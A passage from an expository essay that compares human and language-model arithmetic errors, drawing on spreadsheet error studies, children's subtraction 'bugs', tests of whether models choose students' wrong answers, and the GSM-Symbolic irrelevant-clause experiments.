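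Panko gives a smaller example of the same kind of error, a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. They correctly subtract a dollar from $1.10, but that would give the price of the ball only if the bat cost exactly a dollar.

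### How many errors people catch

Checking the ten-cent answer takes a few seconds, since a $1.00 bat costs only 90 cents more than the ball. People often skip such checks because the answer feels right. In another experiment, described by Panko, spreadsheet developers gave a median estimate of 10% for their chance of having made an error, but 86% had made one.

Checking helps, but people still miss many errors. In Allwood's 1984 study, students solving statistical problems detected and corrected only about half of their logical errors. Inspecting somebody else's work gives similar results. Panko reports that people found 60% of the errors on average across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Some errors are much harder to find than others. In a study of experienced developers, nobody found all 14 errors, and seven of the errors had detection rates below 40%, including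 three below 10%.

Researchers planted the errors in many of these experiments, and planted errors might be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports a test with 97 errors that people had made naturally. Inspectors found 54 of them, or 56%, which is close to the usual result. They found 69% of the errors in carrying out a correct plan and 48% of the errors in the plan itself. Two programs designed to check spreadsheets found almost none of either kind.

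Teams of inspectors find fewer errors than they would if their members missed errors independently. In a 1999 experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. If three people each missed 37% of errors independently, all three would miss only 0.37³, or 5%, and the team would find 95%. The shortfall probably arises because the same errors are hard for everyone to find, much as a model's runs tend to fail on the same questions. Teams may also leave out some errors that their members found.

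The table below applies these detection rates to a 100-cell spreadsheet with the laboratory error rate of 3.9%, assuming that errors in different cells are independent and that the inspectors correct every error they find without adding new ones.

| | Cells still wrong | Chance of at least one wrong cell |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 3.9% | 98% |
| One inspector | 1.4% | 77% |
| Team of three | 0.7% | 49% |

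Imperfect checking also distorts measured error rates. Laboratory tasks have known solutions, so researchers can find every error. With real spreadsheets, as with published proofs, they can count only the errors that somebody notices. Intensive inspections of business spreadsheets, which each took about one person-week, found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells. Inspections that took about three hours per spreadsheet found errors in 0.9%, and a study that relied only on checking software found them in 0.4%. The spreadsheets differed, so effort may not explain the whole difference, but the lowest rate is not evidence that those spreadsheets had the most careful developers.

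Dividing a measured error rate by the share of errors that inspectors catch gives a rough estimate of the true rate. In large collections of software inspections from the 1980s to 2006, inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. Teams of inspectors typically find 60% to 80% of the errors present. If that holds for these collections, a measured rate of 3.7% implies a true rate of 4.6% to 6.2%.

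### How conditions change the rate

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have to predict how often operators will make mistakes, and they have tried to put numbers on the effect of working conditions. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, sorted data from plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments under 20 factors. Three of these set a base error rate: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 include noise, training, fatigue, interruptions and time pressure. Each gets a weight *w*, which is the error rate under the bad condition divided by the rate without it. In the simplest case the weights combine like this:

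error rate = base rate × (1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …)

Suppose a task has a base error rate of 2%, time pressure alone would multiply it by 5, and interruptions alone would double it. Together they raise the rate to 2% × (1 + 4 + 1), or 12%, so the same person doing the same task would make errors six times as often. The accuracy of the method depends on its data, and Xing and colleagues warn in their draft that nobody has independently verified the individual data points.

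An older set of multipliers comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), and Panko reproduces figures from the 1983 edition. Moderately high stress doubles the error rate of a skilled worker who follows a written procedure. It multiplies the rate by 5 for a skilled worker who has to diagnose a problem and keep track of several things, and by 10 for someone with less than six months' experience. Very low stress also doubles the error rate. These multipliers are for plant operators, and stress may affect mental arithmetic differently. But if the clock in the phone game only doubled the players' errors, their error rate for 7 × 8 without it would be 6.7% instead of 13.4%.

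Xing and colleagues also distinguish making an error from running out of time. If a person has a 5% chance of an error and, independently, a 10% chance of not finishing, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. The distinction also matters for models because some runs of the 196-step MD5 calculation described earlier never produced an answer. A study that drops unfinished attempts for one side and counts them as failures for the other measures different things for the two sides.

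### Mental, written and tool-aided arithmetic

A person can multiply mentally, on paper or with a calculator, and a model has rough equivalents of all three. It can give the answer at once, write out its reasoning first, or call a program that does the calculation. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) likens answering at once to mental arithmetic, in which the result of a simple operation can appear without conscious steps.

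Even fairly small models do well on simple sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that four models not trained to follow instructions got 0% to 1.5% of simple additions wrong, and 0% to 0.5% of subtractions. The phone players' average error rate for addition was 3.7%, but they faced different sums, a time limit and a phone keyboard. The models were probably more accurate, though these figures do not show by how much.

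GPT-5's accuracy at long multiplication depends heavily on how much it reasons. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave eight models 500 problems for each of nine tasks and told them not to use a calculator or any other tool. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched to 15 digits. GPT-5 got 14.2% of the multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Its addition improved less, from 76.6% to 98.4%, because it had started much higher.

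The improvement required generating much more text. GPT-5 generated about 21 tokens (words or pieces of words) per multiplication in the first condition and about 8,700 in the second. Long reasoning did not always work. Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 13,700 tokens per multiplication at its maximal setting and still got only 27.8% right, whereas the open model GPT OSS 120B reached 87.2% with about 1,800. Kreitner and colleagues could not see how the companies' proprietary models produced their answers, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the relevant result here is the gap between the two conditions.

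A score of 14.2% would be very poor for a calculator, but not for a person doing mental arithmetic. After practicing for many hours a day for two weeks, the six most enthusiastic players of the phone game could square a three-digit number in under a minute, which Zimmerman and colleagues describe as typical of expert mental calculators. The model's problems were often much longer. Most adults would probably score close to zero on all but the shortest of them, but that would not show that they don't understand multiplication.

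Kreitner and colleagues also scored how many leading digits were right before the first error. With the fully correct answers excluded, their figures imply that GPT-5 typically got about the first three digits right in the minimal condition, which is accurate enough for an estimate but not for an invoice.

A model that reasons in writing is comparable to a person with paper and plenty of time. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers, about the average length in this test, takes 81 single-digit multiplications. A person who got 1% of these wrong and never checked would have only a 44% chance of getting them all right. To match GPT-5's 97.8%, the person could get only about one in 3,600 wrong, even with no mistakes in the additions. Few people could manage this without checking.

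People still make errors with a calculator because they have to type in the numbers. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 20 keystrokes. At the accuracy per keystroke that Panko reports, the chance of at least one wrong key is between about 4% and 10% before any correction. Models with tools can also make errors because, as Kreitner and colleagues point out, the tool calculates correctly but the model must still work out which calculation to request. The closest human figure is the 3.9% error rate for spreadsheet cells, where most of the errors were also in deciding what to calculate. Comparing that figure with a model's score on multiplication without tools would be a mistake.

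Kreitner and colleagues call written reasoning and tools "crutches" that compensate for a lack of built-in numerical skill. The term is fair if the aim is to make models more efficient, which is their paper's subject. It is unfair as a judgement of competence, because it would apply equally to anyone who does arithmetic with pencil and paper.

Models also have a problem-size effect. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier research in which accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer and required more carrying. Small changes to the numbers could turn a right answer into a wrong one, even with the randomness switched off. The human effect described above differs in that it appears even with single-digit numbers, as between 2 × 3 and 7 × 8.

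The problems that are hard for models may also differ from those that are hard for people. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of three versions of a model on problems of two, four and six digits. Accuracy was 97.7% to 99.6% at two digits and lower for longer numbers. But the versions did best, at 96.8% to 100%, when a carry ran through every digit, which looks like the most work on paper. They did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on problems that looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but did not.

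None of these studies gave people and models the same sums under the same conditions. A study that did would also have to decide when to count errors. GPT-5's 97.8% is for final answers, after thousands of tokens in which it could redo any step, while the 21% for experienced spreadsheet developers is for work they had not yet had a chance to correct. Anyone choosing between a person and a model to build a spreadsheet needs the error rate after the usual checking. Suppose a model got 2% of cells wrong and a person 3.9%. The model would be the better choice if nobody inspected the result. But if a team of three inspected the person's work and nobody inspected the model's, the person's spreadsheet would have about a third as many errors as the model's.

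## Students' systematic mistakes and the wrong answers models choose

Children learning written arithmetic make many systematic mistakes. In the 1970s researchers developed methods to identify the wrong rules behind these mistakes, and the same methods help judge whether a model's wrong answers resemble a student's.

### Wrong rules that look like carelessness

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that he made errors at random. In one word problem, he had to add 2,975 and 1,828, and he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column added up to a two-digit number, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. So 5 + 8 = 13 became 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 became 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. He had done the addition on a scratch sheet, so the teacher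 saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

Brown and colleagues argue that students are usually good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. Brown and Burton (1978) gave a precise way to describe such errors in subtraction. They made a small change to the correct procedure, such as deleting a step, so that it reproduced the student's wrong answers. They called these changes "bugs", after the faults in computer programs. In *Repair Theory* (1980), Brown and VanLehn say that a student has a bug only if it generates the student's answers to an entire test, digit by digit.

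### Telling a wrong rule from a slip

One common bug in students' subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. In Ben-Zeev's example, 63 − 29, the student takes 3 from 9 and 2 from 6, and so answers 46 instead of 34.

A single answer of 46 could be a slip by someone who knows how to borrow. A teacher can check by setting new sums and predicting the exact wrong answers. The test should include a sum that the rule gets right and one where the rule and other bugs give different answers. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a second bug that works well for this comparison. Students who have it forget to change a zero to a nine when they borrow across it, so they answer 98 to 305 − 117 but get 315 − 117 right.

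| Sum | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Zero left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 − 35 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 34 |
| 524 − 186 | 338 | 462 | 338 |
| 305 − 117 | 188 | 212 | 98 |

A student who answers 43, 46, 462 and 212 is almost certainly subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A slip usually affects one sum and can produce many different wrong answers. Even if each slip had a one-in-ten chance of matching the answer this rule predicts, three slips would all match only once in a thousand times.

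The error rate of a student who always gets borrowing wrong in subtraction depends almost entirely on the choice of questions. It is 0% on a test without borrowing and 100% on a test where every problem requires it. A model that makes random slips on 10% of all problems would look worse than the student on the first test and far better on the second.

Real tests are harder to diagnose than this one, partly because students can have two bugs at once. One student in VanLehn's examples mishandled zeros and also answered 34 − 14 with 24, which looks like a slip on its own. When the two digits in a column were equal, the student copied the digit instead of writing zero.

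Burton wrote a program called Debuggy to search for bugs automatically. With data from thousands of students, it helped researchers identify 76 bugs in subtraction. Similar studies by others found 68 in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

### Rules that change during a test

The psychologist Kurt VanLehn found that bugs can appear, disappear or replace one another within a single test, without any teaching in between. In *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (1987), he explains this with a bug called Always-Borrow-Left, in which students borrow from the leftmost column even when they should borrow from the adjacent one. In 365 − 109, they reduce the 3 instead of the 6 and get 166, when the answer is 256.

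Textbooks may partly explain these mistakes. These students' textbooks introduced borrowing only with two-column subtraction problems such as 65 − 19, where the next column to the left is also the leftmost. Students who have seen only such examples cannot know which of the two columns to borrow from when there are three, so they get stuck and improvise. In one such problem, they may borrow from the leftmost column and get 166, borrow from the next column and get 256, or skip the step of reducing a digit and get 266.

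One pupil's test shows all three responses. The pupil skipped the step on three problems, borrowed correctly on the next two where the difficulty arose, and borrowed from the leftmost column on seven later ones. The pupil also made slips on four of the problems. According to VanLehn, the theory had predicted this kind of switching before anyone observed it.

This makes slips harder to distinguish from systematic mistakes. If the teacher had set this pupil the same sum three times during the test, the pupil might have given three different answers, which would have looked careless even though the same gap in knowledge caused them all. Likewise, a model that gets a question wrong in some runs and right in others may still lack part of the procedure and fill the gap differently each time.

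Individual bugs are rare. In a sample of 375 students with bugs, six (1.6%) had Always-Borrow-Left, which VanLehn calls "moderately common". The share among all students, including those without bugs, would be lower.

Wrong rules explain many errors, but far from all. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, analysed more than 1,500 problems done by 10-year-olds. They set aside errors in recalling number facts, and accounted for about two thirds of the rest by removing single rules from the correct procedure or adding rules from other kinds of arithmetic. Their explanation is simpler than VanLehn's because it does not assume that students improvise.

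Programs that try to diagnose individual children have done less well. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that such programs failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of the undiagnosed children may have made slips or switched between rules, and others may have followed a rule missing from the program's catalogue.

### Coding models' errors step by step

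A model's written solution gives a researcher more information than a child's final answer. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, wrote ten problems of each of three types and gave each problem three times to each of four models. The three types were multiplying two five-digit numbers, finding two whole numbers from their sum and product, and finding whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as 2*x*² = 3*y*³ (one solution is *x* = 18, *y* = 6). The table shows the number of correct answers out of 30.

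| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (arithmetic) | 2 | 28 | 4 | 30 |
| Sum and product (algebra) | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Whole-number equation (number theory) | 8 | 21 | 20 | 25 |

Zhang and Graf then divided the solutions to problem sets with wrong answers into steps and gave each step one of four labels:

- Conditionally correct: the step is right, given whatever came before it.
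- Procedural error: the step contains a mistake in copying, arithmetic or rearranging symbols.
- Conceptual error: the step misunderstands the problem or misapplies a mathematical idea.
- Impasse: the solver cannot continue.

Most steps were labeled conditionally correct, a label that prevents one early mistake from making every later step count as wrong. Procedural errors were the most common, especially in GPT-4o's work, while conceptual errors were most noticeable in the whole-number equations.

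The labels came from o1, one of the four models under test, and human experts then verified them. To measure the reliability of the labels, Zhang and Graf had one expert check 70 steps from the multiplication problems. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.737 between o1 and the expert, and 0.366 between GPT-4o and the expert. Correcting for chance matters because most steps are correct, so a coder who approved every step would often agree with the expert. Zhang and Graf also report that 91.5% of labels matched exactly. If that figure refers to o1's labels for these 70 steps, chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement.

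Even the higher kappa probably overstates the reliability of the coding. The expert saw the model's labels before judging them, which makes agreement more likely than if the expert had assigned labels independently. The check also covered only multiplication, where a wrong digit is easier to identify than a misunderstanding in number theory.

The coding may also have missed errors. Zhang and Graf found no clear procedural or conceptual errors in DeepSeek-V3's multiplications, GPT-4o's algebra or o1's number theory, although these sets contain 12 wrong final answers in total. They suggest that models are prone to subtle numerical inaccuracies because they predict text instead of calculating. But a complete solution with a wrong answer must contain a wrong step, so an inaccuracy of this kind would appear in the solution. o1 labelled its own number theory solutions, and it could easily have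 overlooked the same mistake twice.

A "procedural error" in this scheme may also come from a wrong rule rather than a slip. If a child writes 6 in the units column of 63 − 29, a coder could reasonably label it an arithmetic mistake, even when the child is following a rule of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. Diagnosing such a bug requires a pattern across many sums, whereas each label describes an error in one step.

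Zhang and Graf's last experiment gives better evidence that some of the errors were slips. When two copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed each problem, their score on the whole-number equations rose from 21 to 30 out of 30. GPT-4o's score on multiplication rose from 2 to 14. If both copies had been making the same systematic error, discussion would probably have helped much less. But discussion also produces more written working, which improves models' arithmetic by itself.

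### Whether models pick the same wrong answers as students

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models with students directly, which none of this coding did. They used 3,202 multiple-choice questions from three educational platforms. Every question had four options, answers from at least 50 students and an error rate above 5%. On average, 58.9% of students answered the 807 mathematics questions correctly, compared with 60.5% for all subjects. The other questions covered biology, physics, social sciences, humanities and reading comprehension.

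The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All are small or old by current standards. Liu and colleagues measured which options a model favoured in two ways. In the first, they gave the model the question with all four options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter, from A to D. In the second, they gave the model only the question and calculated the probability it gave to the text of each option, averaged over the tokens so that long answers were not at a disadvantage.

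They first tested whether students more often chose the wrong options to which a model assigned higher probabilities. For the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37 with lettered options and between 0.13 and 0.18 with separate texts. At 0.37, a straight-line prediction from the model's probabilities would account for about 14% of the variation in students' choices. The correlations tended to be slightly higher for larger models, though with lettered options the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a higher correlation than the 72-billion-parameter one.

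The second test used only the questions that a model got wrong and measured how often the model had picked the students' most common wrong option. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would do so a third of the time.

| Model and size | Wrong answers, lettered | Most common student error | Wrong answers, separate texts | Most common student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 1,781 | 51.6% | 2,116 | 39.0% |
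| Llama, 1 billion | 1,887 | 49.2% | 2,079 | 38.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 794 | 56.5% | 1,630 | 41.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1,259 | 51.4% | 1,684 | 43.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 747 | 54.2% | 1,352 | 43.7% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 435 | 59.3% | 1,323 | 42.6% |
| Random choice | | 33.3% | | 33.3% |

The agreement is well above chance. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, it is 0.39 for the largest Qwen model with lettered options and 0.14 with separate texts. These results pool all six subjects, so agreement in mathematics alone could be higher or lower.

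The method also had a large effect on the error rate. The largest Qwen model got 13.6% of the questions wrong with lettered options and 41.3% with separate texts. Students could compare the options, so it is fairer to compare their average error rate of 39.5% with the lettered results.

Liu and colleagues also report an alignment score, which is the share of students who chose the model's wrong option divided by the share who chose the most common wrong option. In their example, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so a model that picks the second scores 20/30, or 0.67. The models averaged between 0.73 and 0.80 with lettered options. These scores don't necessarily show close agreement, because a model choosing at random among the wrong options in the example would average 0.72.

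The example also suggests a better human baseline than random choice. In it, 65% of students answer incorrectly and 30% pick the most common wrong option, so that option accounts for 46% of students' mistakes. If the real questions are similar, a model that picks the most common wrong option in 59% of its mistakes does so more often than students do.

### Why multiple choice inflates agreement

Multiple choice makes agreement on a wrong answer more likely because it offers few wrong answers. A student who subtracts 29 from 63 without answer options could write dozens of wrong numbers, so two people who both write 46 have probably done something similar. If a question has three wrong options, two people who guess wrongly for unrelated reasons will still agree a third of the time.

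Test writers also tend to choose wrong options that reflect common misconceptions. A student or model that makes an unusual error may not find its answer among the options and has to pick another. The test then doesn't record the unusual error, and the substitute may count as agreement between students and models.

The second test is also limited to questions that a model gets wrong, since it compares the model's mistakes with the students'. The smallest Qwen model therefore contributed 1,781 questions and the largest only 435. These 435 are probably harder or more misleading than average, and a few may have errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, able students and an accurate model would choose the same correct option, and the test would count it as a shared mistake.

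For this reason, the rise from 51.6% to 59.3% does not show that larger models make more student-like mistakes. Testing that would require comparing the models on questions they all got wrong. The correlations avoid this problem because a model assigns probabilities to the wrong options even when it gives the right one the highest probability. They still depend on the three wrong options that the test writer provided.

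### Models that imitate or read students' errors

Teachers might want a model to make a particular mistake on purpose, for example to train new tutors. But models trained on examples of one misconception tend to use it on problems where it doesn't apply, and they get worse at solving those problems correctly. A child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column still gets 78 − 35 right, and a model that imitates the child convincingly must get it right too. Adding correct examples to the training data helps, even if they make up only 25% of it.

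*The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by asking them what students had done in 2,030 images of handwritten mathematics. All 11 were less accurate when the student had made an error. In describing the work, they were about 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate on responses with errors than on error-free responses to the same problem. Untidy handwriting was not the main cause, because a gap remained for the four models retested on neatly redrawn images.

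When models misdescribe a student's erroneous work, they seem partly to describe a correct solution instead. In one example, a student drew 12 squares to represent cups of paint, but a model reported nine, the number in the correct solution. For four models, between 29% and 35% of the wrong descriptions of erroneous work matched what students with correct solutions had usually done. Someone who uses such a model to diagnose systematic mistakes may therefore miss the digits that would reveal the student's wrong rule.

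### What a shared wrong answer shows

Suppose a multiple-choice test asks for 63 − 29, and both a model and most of the students who get it wrong choose 46. Both may have made the mistake for the same reason, such as never having learned to borrow. Or 46 may look more plausible than the other wrong options, in which case students and models could choose it without subtracting. The online abstract of Ben-Zeev's chapter contains this problem with this wrong answer, so the mistake may also have been in the model's training text.

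To test whether the distractor is responsible, the options can be removed so that the model has to produce a number itself. If it still answers 46, the options cannot be the reason. Liu and colleagues' second method comes close to this test, because the model never sees the options together. With this method, the largest Qwen model's agreement with students fell from 59.3% to 42.6%, which would fit the options creating some of the agreement. But the model also got about three times as many questions wrong, so the two figures come from different sets of questions.

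Testing a model on new numbers helps show whether it has memorised a particular mistake. Subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column of 4,163 − 2,729 gives 2,646 instead of 1,434. Few texts are likely to contain that wrong answer. If a model gives it, along with the predicted wrong answers to a dozen other new problems, it is following the rule. Each problem needs several runs because a model might switch between rules, as VanLehn's pupil did. Operand errors, such as answering 24 to 3 × 6, need particular care because these slips are also predictable.

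A model could still have learned the wrong rule from text that contains many students' mistakes. To check this, researchers would have to train two small models on the same text, but with the students' mistakes removed from one model's copy. They could also use VanLehn's explanation of Always-Borrow-Left to test directly for a common cause. One model would learn borrowing only from correct two-column subtraction problems, and another from problems of various lengths. If the first answered 166 to 365 − 109 and the second answered 256, the same gap in teaching would have produced the same mistake in a model as in a child.

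## Word problems with an irrelevant sentence added

Word problems can contain numbers that are irrelevant to the answer, and language models sometimes use them anyway. Since 2024, this has been one of the best-known arguments that models do not understand mathematics. It relies on the claim that a person who understands the problem would ignore the extra number, but the researchers who made the argument did not test that claim.

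### The kiwi problem

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with blanks, then filled in the blanks 50 times. This gave them 50 versions of a 100-question test that differed only in those details, much like the variants that Humanity's First Exam uses to measure consistency.

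Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the 100 original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The original questions may have been in the models' training text. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o, which got 95.0% of the originals and 94.9% of the new versions right. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences are not statistically significant under the assumptions some critics prefer.

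Adding a clause that looks relevant but does not change the answer had a much larger effect. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. The models o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Error rate with new names and numbers | Error rate with an irrelevant clause as well |
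|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 36.9% |
| o1-mini | 5.5% | 34.0% |
| o1-preview | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemma2-27b | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 19.3% | 82.0% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% when the irrelevant sentence was added. Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that models match a problem to similar ones in their training data and copy the steps, instead of working out what the problem means. Many school problems mention a few unusual items because the student has to subtract them, so a model that has learned this pattern will also subtract the small kiwis.

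Some of the other mistakes fit this account well. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The listed prices are current, so the answer is $291. But o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

### Claims about people without any people

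Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores varied between the 50 tests even when only the names changed. They did not give the tests to any students, but they write that this much variation "would not be expected from a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding".

A simple calculation suggests that the expectation is wrong. If a pupil understood every problem but made random slips on 10% of them, the pupil's scores on tests of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores would typically be about 13 points apart. The model Gemma2-9B had a gap of just over 12 points when both names and numbers changed. Its scores averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 points that independent slips would produce at that average.

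The amount of variation alone does not distinguish the model from a pupil who understands the problems and is sometimes careless, but the source of the variation is different. Mirzadeh and colleagues switched off the randomness in most models' word choices, so the new names and numbers must have turned right answers into wrong ones, whereas a pupil may slip without any such change.

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added one of three completely unrelated sentences to mathematics problems: a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, advice about saving money, or a question asking whether the answer could be around 175. They make a similar claim, that people ignore such text when told to solve the problem, but they did not test any people. The claim is plausible for the remark about cats but less so for the suggested number, because psychologists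 have long known that an arbitrary number can pull people's estimates towards it.

DeepSeek R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is an increase of 200%, or three more wrong answers per hundred problems. The Decoder's *cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* overstated the increase in a heading as "300 percent more errors", and heise's *Cats irritate reasoning models* overstated it as more than 300%.

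The added sentences may not have caused even the tripling. In the 4.5% figure, a problem counts as failed if the model got it wrong with any of the three sentences. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts at the original problem would include at least one error 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time. A fair comparison would give the model three attempts at the original problem too. The results for individual sentences avoid this difficulty. The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the suggested number doubled it, but the sentence about cats, which gave the paper its title, left it unchanged.

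### Children and the captain's age

People sometimes use numbers they should ignore. In about 1980, researchers in Grenoble, France, told children aged roughly seven to nine that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of the 97 children, 76 calculated an age from the numbers of animals, for example by adding them to get 36.

A common explanation is that school had taught these children that a teacher's question always has an answer, and that they can find it by doing something with the numbers. They did not believe that a captain's age depends on the cargo. Their approach is close to the pattern matching that Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute to models. Children who do this can still add 26 and 10 correctly, and many presumably go on to understand mathematics well.

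The captain problem has no answer, whereas the kiwi problem has a correct total, which a child could find by leaving one number out. A child who knows that the numbers in the captain problem are useless still needs some confidence to say so to a teacher who seems to expect a number. The captain study therefore shows that many children will calculate with irrelevant numbers, but not how many would subtract the small kiwis.

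Research on ordinary word problems is closer to the kiwi test. Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024), in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, summarise findings that weaker pupils often translate key phrases directly into operations, so they may add up all the numbers whenever they see "in total". Pupils who say they first work out the situation and then plan a calculation solve more problems. Relying on key phrases is a systematic mistake, like the subtraction bugs described earlier, and it goes unnoticed as long as every number in the problem is needed.

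Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, cite psychological studies from 1979, 1999 and 2002 in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, less accurate at solving problems. They do not compare the size of this effect with the effect on models, so readers can't tell from the paper whether an educated adult would lose 1 percentage point or 30 on the questions that GPT-4o answered.

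### The same instructions for people and models

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) gave people and models the same odd prompts, though for a language task. The study started from earlier work by two of the same researchers, which had found that models did about equally well whether their instructions were sensible, irrelevant or misleading. The researchers had taken this as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do, because they assumed people would do worse without sensible ones.

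The basic task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts gave that instruction. Others replaced it with an unrelated remark, such as a complaint about zoning laws, or with an instruction to do something else, such as judging whether the two sentences mean the same thing. Webson and colleagues collected 597 responses through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw one test item, followed by four control items, so nobody could learn the task by practising.

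People ignored the irrelevant remarks and worked out what to do. With one remark about English grammar, people got 79% of the answers right, and the four models got between 67% and 83%. The models' success with irrelevant instructions was therefore similar to people's, though it had been thought inhuman.

People and models differed on the misleading instructions. Given a prompt about whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, but two models, including GPT-4, still judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Across all the misleading prompts, however, GPT-4 resembled people more than the other models did, although its behaviour varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

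These results give some evidence that people would ignore a sentence about cats, since they ignored remarks about zoning and grammar. They are weaker evidence that people would ignore the small kiwis, because a reader has no reason to use the zoning remark. Webson and colleagues also excluded 93 participants who had finished too quickly. This is normal practice in psychology, but it removes some careless people from the human baseline, while all of a model's careless answers are counted.

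### Whether every stated fact should matter

Defenders of the models argue that subtracting the small kiwis is a reasonable way to read the problem, because people normally mention things for a reason. If a shopkeeper says that there are 20 apricots and four are unusually small, a listener may suppose that the small ones aren't for sale. A reader might likewise conclude that Oliver's five small kiwis don't count.

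Boguraev and colleagues argue that a reader can infer something about the writer's purpose from the choice between two equivalent expressions, such as 3*x* + 9 and 3(*x* + 3). They had GPT-4o write word problems from equations and then recover the equations from the problems. It recovered the original order of the equation 52% of the time and the reversed order only 0.2% of the time, so its word problems preserved a difference that doesn't matter mathematically. The researchers suggest that sensitivity to logically unnecessary information may sometimes be useful in models rather than a fault.

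The reply works better for some questions than for others. In another problem from *GSM-Symbolic*, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is presumably $60, the difference between the two purchases. Two models left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" makes the donation sound like a condition of the question, and a person could easily read it the same way. The problem about Liam's shopping doesn't have this ambiguity, because it asks what he should pay now.

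The kiwi problem lies somewhere in between. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, and the question asks how many Oliver has. But a person who was unsure could ask, or answer "190, or 185 without the small ones". The scoring takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it would mark this careful reply as wrong.

If models use the extra facts because their presence suggests that the writer meant them to be used, a warning that some facts are irrelevant should help. Shi and colleagues tested two older OpenAI models on school problems with one added sentence, and accuracy did improve when the prompt told the models to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" or included a solved example containing an irrelevant fact. But some of the added sentences could hardly have seemed relevant to any reader, such as one giving a person's shoe size in a problem about fairground tickets, so ambiguity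 does not explain the errors on those problems.

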